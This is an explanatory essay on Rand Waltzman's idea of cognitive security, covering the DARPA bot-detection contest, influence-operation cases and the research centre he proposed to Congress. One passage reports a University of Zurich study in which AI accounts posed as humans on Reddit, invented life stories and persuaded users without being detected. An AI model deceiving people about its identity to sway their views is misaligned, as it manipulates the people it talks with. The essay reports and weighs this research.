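# Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security: The Concept and the Institutions He Proposed for It

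## Rand Waltzman and the origin of the idea

Cognitive security (COGSEC) is a field that studies how people and organisations influence large groups online, and how to protect those groups from it. The computer scientist Rand Waltzman argued from 2015 that the United States lacked such a field. He wrote that cybersecurity defends machines and networks, but an adversary can often change what people believe without breaking into anything. He proposed a research centre for cognitive security, and in April 2017 he presented his argument to a US Senate subcommittee.

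Waltzman came to the subject from artificial intelligence. According to the Information Professionals Association's *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security*, the web page for an interview with him, he started at Teknowledge, which the association describes as the world's first commercial AI company. He was later an associate professor of computer science at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and a chief scientist at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. He then managed research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military. In May 2015 he moved to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was associate director of research and acting chief technology officer. By the time of the Senate hearing he was a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organisation,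 and he later became its deputy chief technology officer.

### The DARPA programme

At DARPA, Waltzman created and ran Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC), a programme that looked for ways to track how ideas spread on social media, recognise organised persuasion campaigns and counter those of adversaries. In *A Center for Cognitive Security*, the draft of his proposal, he put the programme's budget at $50 million and its output at more than 200 publications. He also credited it with the first major attempt to build a large test bed for social media experiments. These are his own figures for a programme he ran, but there is a detailed public record of one of its exercises.

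*The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which six teams spent four weeks in February and March 2015 looking for "influence bots", automated accounts that pose as people to sway a discussion. The contest needed data in which the bots were already known. A company called Pacific Social had such data from late 2014, when it recorded a competition in which teams used bots against anti-vaccine activists on Twitter. It built a simulated Twitter that replayed this data, with 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets. The contestants had to find 39 pro-vaccination bots without knowing how many there were. A correct guess earned a point, and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point. A team that found every bot early also earned a point for each day left.

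The winning company, Sentimetrix, found all 39 by day 16 of 28 with one wrong guess, for a score of 39 − 0.25 + 12 = 50.75. The University of Southern California's team made no mistakes but needed six more days. Machine learning alone was not enough, because the teams had too few known bots to train on. Sentimetrix's analysts found the first four by inspecting suspicious accounts and 25 more through clustering and network analysis. Only then did they train a classifier, which predicted the last ten. Some bots posted anti-vaccine messages to engage the activists and switched sides later. Sentimetrix caught these by tracking how each account's sentiment changed over time.

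The contest showed that analysts could find covert accounts quickly, at least under favorable conditions. The teams knew the topic and which side the bots were on, and a server told them immediately whether each guess was right. The contest did not measure whether the bots had changed anyone's mind about vaccines, which is much harder to establish and matters more to the argument Waltzman later made.

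### What the internet changed

In making that case, Waltzman repeatedly uses the term "information environment", which the US Defense Department applies to all the people, organisations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. It includes a newspaper's readers as well as its servers. He also refers repeatedly to influence operations, which are organised efforts to change what a target audience believes or does. His written testimony, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber-Enabled Information Operations* (2019), uses a RAND definition that treats "influence operations" and "information operations" as the same thing. The definition covers both gathering tactical information about an adversary and spreading propaganda to gain an advantage.

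Waltzman acknowledged that propaganda is ancient. His brief of September 2015, which survives online as the Information Professionals Association's *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, cites the office that Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith. But he held that the internet had changed influence in three ways. Anyone could now exert it, since a person or small group could reach an audience that would once have cost a fortune to reach. It had become measurable, because platforms record how individuals and crowds respond and how the ties between them shift. It had also become easy to conceal, because the source may be an anonymous stranger or the design of a web page.

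A small contest from 2011 illustrates all three. In *Socialbots*, a 2012 collection of short reports by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis, members of an amateur team, including a New Zealand civil servant, describe a Twitter bot they built named James M. Titus. The bot followed 500 chosen users, linked to a blog of cat photographs and sent stock replies such as "right on baby!" to anyone who wrote to it. The organisers gave one point for each target who followed the bot and three for each tweet that mentioned it. In two weeks James collected 107 follows and 198 mentions, for a total of 701 points. A rival team launched a second bot to warn people about James, but this gained James points because many of them tweeted at it to ask whether it was a bot.

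The scoring also shows a weakness in the second claim. Follows and mentions measure attention, and people can pay attention to an account without believing it. A propagandist can use a platform's data to see which message drew more replies, but would need evidence from outside the platform to know whether it changed a vote or a vaccination decision. The claim about concealment also needs qualifying. Ordinary users did not detect James, but the DARPA contestants found their 39 bots, and Waltzman told the senators that existing technology could identify the bots and paid trolls in Russia's campaigns, which he thought relatively unsophisticated.

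### Operation Valhalla

Waltzman opened his spoken testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee with a story from Iraq. He said that in March 2006 an American special forces battalion fought a death squad of Jaish al-Mahdi (the Mahdi Army), the militia of the Shi'ite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. The soldiers killed 16 men, captured 16, freed a badly beaten hostage and destroyed a weapons cache. (In his written version, he called the incident Operation Valhalla and gave the figures as 16 or 17 dead and 17 captured.) By the time the soldiers got back to their base, within an hour, other militiamen had returned to the scene, laid out the bodies on prayer mats, photographed them with a mobile phone and published the pictures, with press releases in English and Arabic saying that the Americans had murdered unarmed men at prayer. The soldiers had filmed the whole action, yet the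 military took almost three days to respond, and an investigation kept the battalion out of service for 30 days.

News reports from the time do not use that name, but they describe a raid on 26 March 2006 in the Hayy Ur district of Baghdad. The militia, the hostage and the approximate number of dead all match his story. The reports support his main point but correct some details.

Iraqi troops played a much larger part in the raid than Waltzman described. US Army photographs in the Long War Journal's *Jaafari's allies denounce the Hayy Ur raid while MNF-I disputes the allegations* (2006) show men of the 1st Iraqi Special Operations Forces Brigade with the captured weapons. The captions describe a "small weapons cache" of two grenade launchers with five rounds, three AK-47 rifles and some ammunition, whereas Waltzman told the senators it was a major one. The death toll was disputed from the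 start. The Long War Journal's *U.S. vs. the Mahdi Army* reported that the first news accounts put the dead at 18 to 21 militiamen, while Iraq's minister of state for national security said that 37 unarmed people had been tied up and shot.

The three days of silence also need qualifying. American commanders were already disputing the massacre story, and had photographs of the weapons, while Iraqi politicians were still making their first statements. VOA News' *Iraqi Commander Contradicts Shi'ite Account of Deadly Raid* (2006) recounts that the man who had led the Iraqi force spoke to reporters from *Time* and CBS News only on the Wednesday, three days after the Sunday raid. He said that his men had fought their way in past gunmen guarding a hostage, and that they had found no prayer mats.

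By then the accusation had led Baghdad's governor to suspend cooperation with US forces pending an independent investigation, and the main Shi'ite alliance to call off a round of talks on forming a government. These consequences were more serious than the sidelined battalion in Waltzman's version, and they came about partly through traditional media. Ministers and other politicians repeated the accusation to news agencies and broadcasters, which gave it an authority that mobile phone pictures would have lacked. The incident is therefore weaker evidence for the power of social media than Waltzman made it out to be.

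The people involved agreed with Waltzman about why the reply was slow. An American soldier who had advised at the scene said, in TIME's *Iraqi Commander Says, "We Didn't Find a Mosque"*, that his side could have told its story just as quickly, but every statement had to go up the chain of command for approval. An American officer admitted that the enemy was constantly getting its story out first. Waltzman cited a 2009 article by Cori Dauber in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, on the rearranged bodies. That is the American account, and Iraqi officials had given the opposite one.

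### Who coined the term

The term "cognitive security" entered Waltzman's writing in September 2015, and the documents show that it replaced an earlier name. That month the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington, published a brief in which he called for a "Center for Information Environment Security". The Information Professionals Association, a society he co-founded, republished the brief with the subtitle "The Need for Cognitive Security", and in this version he calls for a "Center for Cognitive Security". A note at the end gives the original place and date of publication but doesn't mention the change, so anyone who finds only the republished text will assume the phrase was in the original.

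His draft proposal for the centre is a separate document. The association's web page for it has no date, but Waltzman cited it in his testimony as a work of September 2015. He used COGSEC throughout, except in one sentence where the centre's experts are to manage "the full spectrum of information environment security issues". In the republished brief, the matching sentence ends with "cognitive security issues". Waltzman most likely first thought of his subject as information environment security and changed the label around the time he wrote the proposal.

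The Information Professionals Association credits Waltzman with coining the term "cognitive security", but he helped found the association, so it is not an independent source.

The idea behind the phrase is older. At the start of the 2000s, researchers at Dartmouth College ran a Semantic Hacking Project, which dealt with attacks on the meaning of information rather than on the machines that carry it. One of their concerns was that whoever sets the definition of a disputed word can steer the argument that follows. In 2002, more than a decade before Waltzman named the defence, three of them, George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson, published an article on "cognitive hacking", meaning an attack on an information system that succeeds only if it changes what users perceive and do. One of their examples was a forged press release of August 2000 about the technology company Emulex, whose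 shares lost more than half their value before trading stopped. Waltzman used the same term in his brief and gave a similar example, a false report of explosions at the White House that was sent from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account in 2013 and briefly sank the stock market.

Tim Hwang, a writer and researcher who worked on social bots, is a closer rival for the phrase itself. In *I'm Not a Real Friend, But I Play One on the Internet*, a talk for a hacker conference, Hwang (2012) predicted that social engineering, the deception of individuals to get into a computer system, would grow into a broader "social hacking". Its practitioners would treat human networks like computer networks, attacking and defending them on similar principles. In a later essay, published by Motherboard as *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, he called for tools to develop "a kind of 'cognitive' security".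 He explained that these tools would protect the integrity of the online social environment, as computer security protects the integrity of machines. His quotation marks around "cognitive" suggest he was trying out a new expression.

The essay is undated. Hwang mentions in it that the British army had created a brigade of "Facebook warriors" in April, which suggests it dates from after April 2015. It could have appeared before or after Waltzman's September texts.

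The two men's arguments are also very similar. Hwang described persuasion as becoming more quantitative, precise and invisible, while Waltzman called it quantifiable and concealable. Both expected an arms race. Waltzman derived COGSEC from social engineering, as Hwang had derived social hacking. His proposal also warned that the techniques that strengthen a community can break it apart, a point Hwang and his co-authors had made about bots in 2012. The two were also connected through work. Hwang's company, Pacific Social, supplied the data for the DARPA contest, and Subrahmanian and colleagues list him as an additional author of their report. Either man could have got the phrase from the other, or it could have come out of conversations around the programme.

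*What is Cognitive Security?* explains that computer security specialists usually use the phrase "cognitive security" to mean AI software, modelled on human thinking, that detects threats to computer systems. A search for the phrase's earliest appearance would therefore not be enough to show who first used it in Waltzman's sense. Waltzman made it the name of a field and of a proposed institution in September 2015, but it remains unclear whether he or Hwang used the phrase first.

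## What Waltzman means by cognitive security, and how it differs from cybersecurity

### Two definitions

In his 2015 draft proposal, Waltzman presented cognitive security as a new field, based on his prediction that researchers, governments, social platforms and private actors would enter "a continual arms race to influence — and protect from influence" large groups of people online. He wrote that the techniques could serve ethical or unethical ends, such as stamping out false rumours or spreading disinformation.

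By April 2017, Waltzman was using a narrower definition of cognitive security, as a form of defence. In *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman*, the published text of his remarks to the Senate subcommittee, he used the term for the approach and technologies that would counter the manipulation of entire populations, a problem he thought traditional cybersecurity did little to address.

"Protecting minds from manipulation" is a fair summary of the 2017 definition, but it covers only part of what Waltzman meant. He never withdrew the earlier version, and his written testimony for the same hearing, which the Senate Armed Services Committee printed, repeats the passage about the arms race almost word for word. He also wanted researchers to work on exerting influence, perhaps for defensive purposes. The research agenda in his 2015 draft includes countering adversaries with semi-automated "narrative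 creation", guided by models that predict how a population will respond.

### The contrast with computer security

Waltzman distinguished cognitive security from the study of social engineering in computer security in three ways. Social engineers deceive a few individuals, typically by coaxing a secret out of a gullible employee in a one-to-one conversation, while cognitive security deals with biases that large publics share. Social engineers use deception to get into a computer system, while in an influence operation the influence is "an end unto itself". Specialists had also mostly discussed social engineering in qualitative terms, but he wanted formal models and measurement.

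People who post a false report usually want it to cause something else, such as a riot or a fall in share prices. Waltzman's point about ends is that they can achieve this without compromising a computer. His point about measurement describes an ambition for a field that barely existed. He was also comparing that field with only one part of computer security, and much of computer security is already quantitative.

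Computer security also paid more attention to people than Waltzman implied. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency who testified beside him, defined cyberspace as technology, people and the procedures that link the two. He told the senators that attackers mainly exploit human error and failures of procedure. But Inglis described people as weak points in the defence of a system, whereas Waltzman changed the aim to defending the people themselves.

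### Three attacks

Waltzman sorted attacks by whether they exploit technical features of the information environment, "psychosocial" ones (how people think and how groups behave) or both.

His example of a mixed attack is the false report from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account on 23 April 2013. He put the damage at roughly $136 billion in share value, which was lost and regained within about five minutes. According to the International Business Times, Reuters calculated $136.5 billion from a 0.93 percent fall in the total value of the S&P 500 index, then about $14.6 trillion. The Press Herald gave $134 billion, and WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gave $121 billion. These were paper losses, and the Press Herald reported that prices fell for two minutes and began to climb after the agency announced that the report was false.

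The attack was technically ordinary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* (2016) describes charges against a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government. Prosecutors alleged that the group hijacked accounts through spear-phishing, sending tailored messages to trick chosen people into giving up their passwords. They also alleged that in April 2013 one member took over a prominent media organisation's Twitter account and reported a bomb at the White House. If the hackers got the organisation's password through spear-phishing, they used the kind of social engineering that Waltzman thought too narrow a concern, and better account security could have stopped them before any investor saw the message.

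The role of psychology in the crash is less clear than Waltzman suggested. He credited the attackers with understanding how the market would react, but computer programs did much of the selling. Some traders told the Press Herald they thought the programs had reacted directly to the tweet, while others thought the programs had reacted to a pause in buying by people who had read it. Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, consider causal claims hard to make because events moved so fast and firms keep their algorithms secret. The damage may have come from nervous traders who believed the tweet and held back, or from software that counted alarming words and sold, in which case the hackers had fed bad input to a machine and did not need anyone to believe the tweet.

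Waltzman's example of an attack with no technical component comes from India. According to his written testimony, a Hindu girl complained in 2013 that a Muslim boy had verbally abused her, and her brother and cousin killed the boy. As clashes spread, someone posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption identifying the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslims. The video came from another country, but rumours spread that a mob had murdered the brother and cousin in revenge. Waltzman says it took 13,000 troops to put down the violence.

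These were the riots around Muzaffarnagar, in the state of Uttar Pradesh, which killed more than 50 people. Waltzman was right about the video, which showed a 2010 lynching in Sialkot, Pakistan, according to *A Dangerous Trend*. But he left out the crucial fact that a mob really had killed the two cousins, on 27 August. The Indian Express reports that a court later sentenced seven men to life in prison for their murder.

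His figure of 13,000 troops is also doubtful. The Deccan Chronicle counted 38 companies of soldiers, paramilitaries and riot police. At a little over a hundred people per company, that makes 4,000 or 5,000, so his figure either includes ordinary police or is too high.

The video was not solely to blame for the riots, either. According to BOOM's *Muzaffarnagar Riots a Case of Intelligence Failure in More Ways Than One*, an official commission listed 14 reasons for the riots and held that the authorities' mishandling of the three murders had led to them. The state government blamed social media, but it had an obvious interest in doing so, and Governance Now's *Muzaffarnagar riots* raises the question of whether it was avoiding responsibility.

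Waltzman used the Associated Press and Indian cases to explain what he called cognitive vulnerability. In the brief that the Information Professionals Association republished, he defined it as a premise that an audience is predisposed to accept without much critical thinking because it appeals to existing fears or anxieties. In his draft proposal, he used the phrase more loosely to mean susceptibility to false information. At Muzaffarnagar, people were ready to accept the video out of fear, but also because they knew that something very like it had just happened nearby. A true belief that makes a false one easier to accept can't be patched like a flaw in software.

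In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. Waltzman used the term "cognitive denial-of-service attack" for a case in Moscow in December 2011 that involved no false reports. By his account, opponents of the Russian government planned a demonstration in Triumfalnaya Square and used the hashtag #Triumfalnaya to mark tweets that contained instructions. Government supporters then used software to post junk under the same hashtag at ten messages a second. Twitter's servers could easily handle that load, but someone who took three seconds to read a message would find thirty new ones waiting.

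Waltzman told the senators that the flood "destroyed the operation" and that Twitter let it continue because it broke none of the company's rules. He gave no source for the rate or the outcome. The case shows how such an attack would work but is weak evidence that this one succeeded.

### Manipulation and persuasion

Security engineers can recognise an intrusion because someone has specified how a server should behave and who may change it. There is no comparable specification of what a person should believe or who may influence them. People change their minds because of friends, sermons, advertisements and news, none of which needs permission. Similarly, Gavin Wilde (2024) argues in *From Panic to Policy* that economists and doctors can compare a catastrophe with a model of normal functioning, but scholars of communication have no such baseline.

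The parallel with cybersecurity works best for the flooding of the Moscow hashtag. People who searched for the hashtag wanted the organisers' instructions and could not find them, much as visitors to an overloaded website cannot get the page they asked for. A platform could filter out the junk without judging anyone's politics. The parallel is much weaker for persuasion, because the defender has to decide which changes of mind count as damage.

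Waltzman never gives a test for this, though his writings suggest several. One is whether the material is false, but that test would miss most of the output of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, by the estimate of Clint Watts, another witness at the 2017 hearing. Watts rated RT's output as 70 percent true, 20 percent manipulated truth and 10 percent false, and added that some mainstream outlets would not score very differently. The test would also miss the stolen emails that Russia used in 2016, which were damaging because they were genuine.

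Emotion is no better as a test. In *Emerging Cognitive Threats*, Waltzman (2025) describes emotional manipulation as central to all deception and influence operations, but he also approvingly quotes the finding that nobody can make rational decisions without emotions. If so, appealing to fear does not in itself make a message illegitimate, and a defender still has to distinguish a scare story from a fair warning.

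Concealment is a more promising criterion. In the same essay, Waltzman asks how users can avoid mistaking targeted persuasion for a natural encounter. He imagines an adversary who hacks into a virtual meeting place for troops and plants a conversation between two soldiers to spread panic among those who overhear it. The listeners would be wrong about who was speaking and why, even if every word were true. A rule against this kind of deception would cover bots, paid trolls and hijacked accounts. But it would also cover a dissident who writes under a false name, and it would miss RT, which broadcasts openly under its own name.

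In practice, Waltzman mostly judges influence by who is speaking, and he writes of adversaries and malicious actors. His 2015 brief quotes Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, who considered the "conscious and intelligent manipulation" of mass opinion an important part of democracy. It also quotes Dmitry Kiselev, the head of a Russian state media group, who called objectivity a myth. Waltzman offers both quotations as context and does not say where he would draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence. Knowing who is speaking may help an army decide which messages to watch, but it doesn't show that everyone who agrees with those messages has been manipulated.

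A defender can still do a good deal without a theory of how people ought to form their beliefs. Platforms can secure accounts, filter out large volumes of junk and expose bots. Anyone can correct a specific factual claim, such as one about the origin of the Sialkot video. Watts suggested that the State Department publish live footage when a foreign outlet invents an attack, as he said Russian media had tried to do in 2016 with a supposed siege of Incirlik air base in Turkey.

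The difficulty starts when the defender warns the public against a campaign that includes real people with sincere opinions, or promotes its own story. Wilde argues that government agencies cannot be credibly neutral when they do either. He also thinks that officials who see foreign influence behind every unwelcome narrative will be tempted to run similar operations themselves, and he cites a small network of fake profiles that US Central Command reportedly created.

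Waltzman told senators that the same technology for studying online communities and their narratives can help an attacker influence an audience and help a defender detect an adversary's campaign. Computer security has a similar overlap, but consent makes it manageable because a company can hire people to break into its own network, though nobody can give such consent for a whole public.

### Whether mass influence works

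In arguing for a new field, Waltzman assumes that influence operations can change what large numbers of people think or do. This is easier to test if we separate how many people a message reached, whether it changed their beliefs and whether it changed their behaviour. The Moscow flood, if it worked, kept people away from a demonstration without changing their opinion of the government.

In 2017 Waltzman relied mainly on a RAND paper by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, who used psychological experiments to argue that Russian propaganda could be highly effective. They noted, for instance, that people are poor judges of whether information is true, and that familiar messages can be appealing even when false. Such findings explain how propaganda might work, but they don't show that a particular campaign changed anyone's mind.

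Gregory Eady and colleagues looked for such a change in a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*. They studied exposure to tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran a covert influence campaign during the 2016 US election. As Wilde reports, they found no significant link between this exposure and later changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. A 2019 study had found that the agency's Twitter activity predicted movements in the election polls, but that correlation does not show that the activity caused them. The 2023 study covered only Twitter, could not rule out a small effect, and did not cover the stolen emails, which reached the public largely through established media.

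Wilde places this result in a longer history of research on media influence. Between the world wars, American scholars assumed that the media acted directly on a passive public, an idea later researchers mocked as the "hypodermic needle" model. By the 1960s, the sociologist Joseph Klapper argued that media mostly reinforce views people already hold. Wilde also cites research from the 2020 US election in which significant changes to people's experience of Facebook and Instagram did not significantly alter their attitudes or polarisation. He argues that propaganda's success depends on conditions already present in a society, and that alarm about foreign manipulation distracts leaders from those conditions and may itself weaken trust in democracy.

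RAND's *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019) takes a similar view of the record. It describes the campaigns' effects so far as relatively marginal and some efforts as counterproductive, but warns that the techniques could have a greater impact in future. It also concludes that such campaigns work only as far as a society's vulnerabilities allow, which is close to Waltzman's idea of cognitive vulnerability. Waltzman and Wilde agree that an audience's existing fears and grievances matter, but Waltzman wanted tools to detect and counter hostile messages, while Wilde would start by addressing domestic causes of distrust, such as corruption and unresponsive government.

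Research on conversational AI gives Waltzman more support, at least on changes of belief. *Rethinking Cognitive Security* describes an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Over four months, AI accounts posing as people posted more than 1,000 comments, inventing life stories to suit what the AI had inferred about each user. The personalised comments scored far higher on the forum's persuasion points than those of nearly all human commenters, and nobody detected that they came from AI. In a February 2026 interview listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, David Rand of Cornell University discussed research showing that conversational AI can shift voters' political views, and described how chatbots can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence.

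These results are compatible with the null finding from 2016, because a tweet that someone scrolls past influences them much less than a conversation that addresses their objections. But a persuader first has to get people into the conversation, and the Reddit users had gone to a forum where they expected to have their views challenged. Their points measured only reported changes of mind, not what they did afterwards. Rand's work on conspiracy theories also shows that persuasion can replace a false belief with a better-supported one, so the power to persuade is not a threat in itself.

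In his 2025 essay, Waltzman describes experiments at Stanford University in which researchers blended each participant's features into a photograph of a political candidate. Participants did not notice, even when the blend contained 40 percent of their own face, and in one experiment the vote shifted by 20 percent compared with a control group. The photographs clearly influenced participants without giving them a reason to change their vote. However, the election was a mock one, so their choice of candidate had no consequences.

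Waltzman could fairly answer the sceptics that average effects are a poor measure of danger. Just a few hundred people acting on a false report can start a riot, and a market can fall before anyone has time to correct one. He could add that the Russian operations of 2016 were crude, as he told the senators, and that AI can now tailor an argument to each person at little expense. These points justify studying the problem and preparing quick corrections. They are not enough to support his larger claim at the hearing, that operations in the information environment were starting to play a dominant role in politics, terrorism, geopolitical warfare and even business.

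## The institutions he proposed and what became of them

Waltzman proposed ways to organise against mass influence without waiting for proof that it works. He asked the senators for a research centre and a study of the laws and government structure that cognitive security would need.

### The Center for Cognitive Security

In his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Waltzman described the Center for Cognitive Security as a nonprofit that would be part of a larger nongovernmental organisation with international credibility and close ties to governments, companies, universities and public interest groups. Its experts would come from cognitive science, computer science, engineering, social science, psychology, security and public policy, as well as marketing and political campaigning.

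He gave the Center six functions:

1. Bring experts together to develop policies and strategies.
2. Set technology goals, and find commercial products and research results that would help to meet them.
3. Work with the people who would use the technology on techniques for applying it.
4. Write a research agenda.
5. Produce training materials and hold workshops and conferences.
6. Maintain a response team to identify influence campaigns and send out warnings.

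The Center would have a core staff, but many of its experts would stay at their own institutions, so it would need the power to award grants and contracts. Waltzman wanted the US government to fund the Center fully for the first five years while it looked for money from industry and other private sources. He did not say how much it would cost.

Waltzman had given examples of the research in his 2015 draft. He wanted algorithms that could detect and track memes in real time and recognise organised persuasion campaigns, models of how a story spreads, and ways to follow it from social media into newspapers and television. Almost every example is software or a mathematical model, despite the mix of disciplines he had promised. The weakest point in his case for the field is that none of them would test whether a campaign had changed what people believe.

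Waltzman told the senators that the Center "would not be operational", yet he gave it a response team. He may have been thinking of the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about flaws in software and belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, where he used to work. Users can respond to those warnings by installing a fix. But to warn about an influence campaign, the Center would have had to name a message and the people spreading it, some of whom might sincerely believe it, and so would have taken part in the argument. It would have needed rules about whom it could name, how certain it had to be and how it would correct mistakes, but Waltzman proposed none.

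The research on semi-automated "narrative creation" makes this problem worse. If the same organisation warns the public about manipulation and develops tools for writing persuasive stories, people have good reason to distrust its warnings. Waltzman could have given the two jobs to separate bodies.

Waltzman acknowledged that federal money could damage the Center's credibility by making it look as though Washington had undue influence over its work. As an alternative, he proposed a mixture of foundation grants and support from international nongovernmental organisations, giving the United Nations as an example. The UN is a poor example because it is an organisation of governments, and Russia, the main adversary in his testimony, has a veto in its Security Council.

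### The study

Waltzman suggested that a body such as the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals, should carry out the study. That body would identify which laws and policies made operations in the information environment "difficult to impossible", how the government could update them, and what kind of organisation the government needed to manage cognitive security.

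Waltzman worded the first question as though the law were an obstacle. He did not ask what the restrictions were for, or what the public would lose if Congress relaxed them. A Pentagon office also seems an odd choice for a study that would have to deal with privacy and free speech at home. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to disband the Office of Net Assessment and draw up a plan for rebuilding it.

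The senators did not take up either proposal at the hearing. They asked Waltzman about network security and recruiting skilled staff, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said that recruitment deserved an urgent study of its own. Neither the Center nor the study Waltzman proposed appears to have gone ahead.

### A whole-of-nation defence

Waltzman also thought each country should design its own defence against Russian influence, because cultures and histories differ. Each defence should be "whole-of-nation", meaning that government, the armed forces, intelligence agencies, industry, the media, universities and citizens' groups would coordinate their efforts. A discreet US special operations force could support individual countries and help them work together.

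Newspapers and universities are valuable to this arrangement largely because audiences consider them independent, and coordinating with intelligence agencies would put that reputation at risk. Waltzman said the strategy should include ways to build trust between the defenders and the public, but he did not describe any.

The partners would rely on what he called information maps. These are databases that show how information flows between people and organisations, and they change as the flows change. Partners would use AI software to query them. A map for a European country might have Russian sources on one side, such as the broadcaster RT, the Russkiy Mir foundation, paid trolls and the political parties that Moscow funds. The other side would show the ministries, newspapers, think tanks and citizens' groups that receive the material. Defenders could see which route a story was taking and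 plan a joint response. Waltzman said the technology already existed in forms they could adapt.

Such a map could cast suspicion on lawful groups. Waltzman's list of possible Russian sources includes think tanks in the target country and cross-border religious groups. Some of these may agree with Moscow on an issue without taking its money or instructions, and investigators would need other evidence to distinguish them from groups that do.

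In November 2017 he gave a talk in Florida titled "The Information Environmental Protection Agency". According to the University of Central Florida's announcement of the event, *The Need for Cognitive Security* (2017), he considered the pollution of the information environment an existential threat to democracy and thought it came from domestic as well as foreign sources. Despite the title, the abstract does not describe an agency or its powers, staff or legal basis, and much of it repeats his remarks to the Senate. He does not appear to have published a fuller plan.

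The comparison with the Environmental Protection Agency would have needed a lot of work. The EPA can limit the lead in drinking water because chemists can measure lead and doctors know what it does to people. Nobody has an equivalent measure for information. An agency with power over domestic sources would also regulate Americans' speech, which the First Amendment often protects even when it is false.

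### Access to social media data

A year after the hearing, Waltzman told the technology journalist Tamlin Magee that the Chinese, the Russians, Hezbollah and the Mafia all had unrestricted access to Americans' public social media data, as did "everybody except the United States government". As an example of the restrictions he objected to, he cited the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. He said that its staff could not download data directly, saw only a sanitised version without account names, and had to attribute everything they put out. He asked how they could write a message without knowing who would read it, and called them "completely ineffective".

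Waltzman knew the history of these limits well. In 2002 DARPA began Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by combining data from many agencies. Congress cut off its funding the following year because of fears of mass surveillance. Waltzman told Magee that the affair had almost put an end to DARPA, and that it still affected him when he ran his own programme there a decade later. He contrasted this with Singapore, where the project's former head, John Poindexter, helped the government build a similar system. An older legal barrier is the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies, with some exceptions, to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights. A collection of political posts with names attached comes close to being such a record.

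Waltzman's comparison with foreign powers leaves out the reason for these rules. A foreign government that reads an American's posts can try to mislead him, but his own government can also investigate him, refuse him a job or put him on a watch list. Waltzman testified that an influence campaign starts by dividing a population into communities, partly by politics, and working out who in each is most susceptible to which messages. A government that did this to its own population, even to detect a hostile campaign, would be keeping files on its citizens' opinions.

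Waltzman's complaint is more reasonable for foreign audiences, whom the Global Engagement Center existed to reach. Even with those audiences, analysts often have to look at an account to tell whether it belongs to an American.

He also exaggerated the government's lack of access. Clint Watts, a researcher at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the same hearing that agencies paid contractors to read and sort public material from the internet. Watts blamed the agencies' difficulties on security clearances and on offices where staff had only a narrow set of tools. The government could fix some of these problems without changing any privacy law.

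### What Lumpkin and Watts wanted

Michael Lumpkin, who had run the Global Engagement Center, already had an answer to Waltzman's question about organisation. He wanted Congress to give the centre a position like that of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. In late 2016 Congress had told the centre to lead the whole government's work against foreign propaganda, but it ranked no higher than half a dozen bureaus in the State Department alone, so in practice it could only make suggestions. Lumpkin also wanted more money for the centre, whose 2017 budget was below $40 million, while killing a single important terrorist could cost hundreds of millions.

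Watts doubted that more coordination would help. In his experience, when every agency shares responsibility for a problem, each puts its main job first. He wanted a task force under a single agency instead. A whole-of-nation effort would involve many more participants and could easily have the same trouble. Watts agreed with Waltzman that the first step was to map Russia's campaign, but he wanted analysts to study the people behind it and then build their own tools. He dismissed commercial software that draws networks of dots and coloured lines as "snake oil". For the public, he proposed an independent rating agency that would score news outlets for accuracy and display the score beside each story.

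Watts also said that he and his colleagues had tracked Russian operations with home computers and some credit cards. If so, detecting campaigns did not require a federally funded centre. Waltzman's case for a centre is stronger for slow, expensive work, such as long-term studies of how campaigns affect their audiences, but he did not include such studies in his examples.

### What the government set up

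Congress later authorised a body that resembles Waltzman's Center, the Social Media Data and Threat Analysis Center. A provision of the defence act for 2020, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allowed the Director of National Intelligence to help an independent nonprofit set up the centre and to spend up to $30 million on it. A year later Congress required the Director to provide this help, with a deadline of 1 June 2021.

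This centre had a narrower purpose than Waltzman's and much more detailed rules, which address several weaknesses in his design. It would bring social media companies and outside researchers together to analyse data on foreign influence networks, keep a searchable archive and publish a quarterly report on trends. Congress required it to publish its ethical standards, its criteria for admitting researchers and the conditions under which it would share information with the government. It also had to develop controls against misuse of the data. None of its eleven functions involved writing counter-narratives.

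Despite the resemblance, Congress may not have got the idea from Waltzman. Lawmakers did not mention him or cognitive security when they gave their reasons, which included the work of independent analysts who had traced Russian networks using data that the platforms gave to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In February 2021 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2021) published a letter in support of establishing the centre, but it is unclear whether the centre ever opened.

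The same defence act created the Foreign Malign Influence Center, an office inside ODNI. *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center*, from the Congressional Research Service, links its creation to the intelligence agencies' findings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and dates its activation to 23 September 2022. On ODNI's web page *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, the office described its job as bringing together intelligence on foreign influence from across the agencies. As a government office that coordinated secret intelligence, it had little in common with the independent research centre Waltzman wanted.

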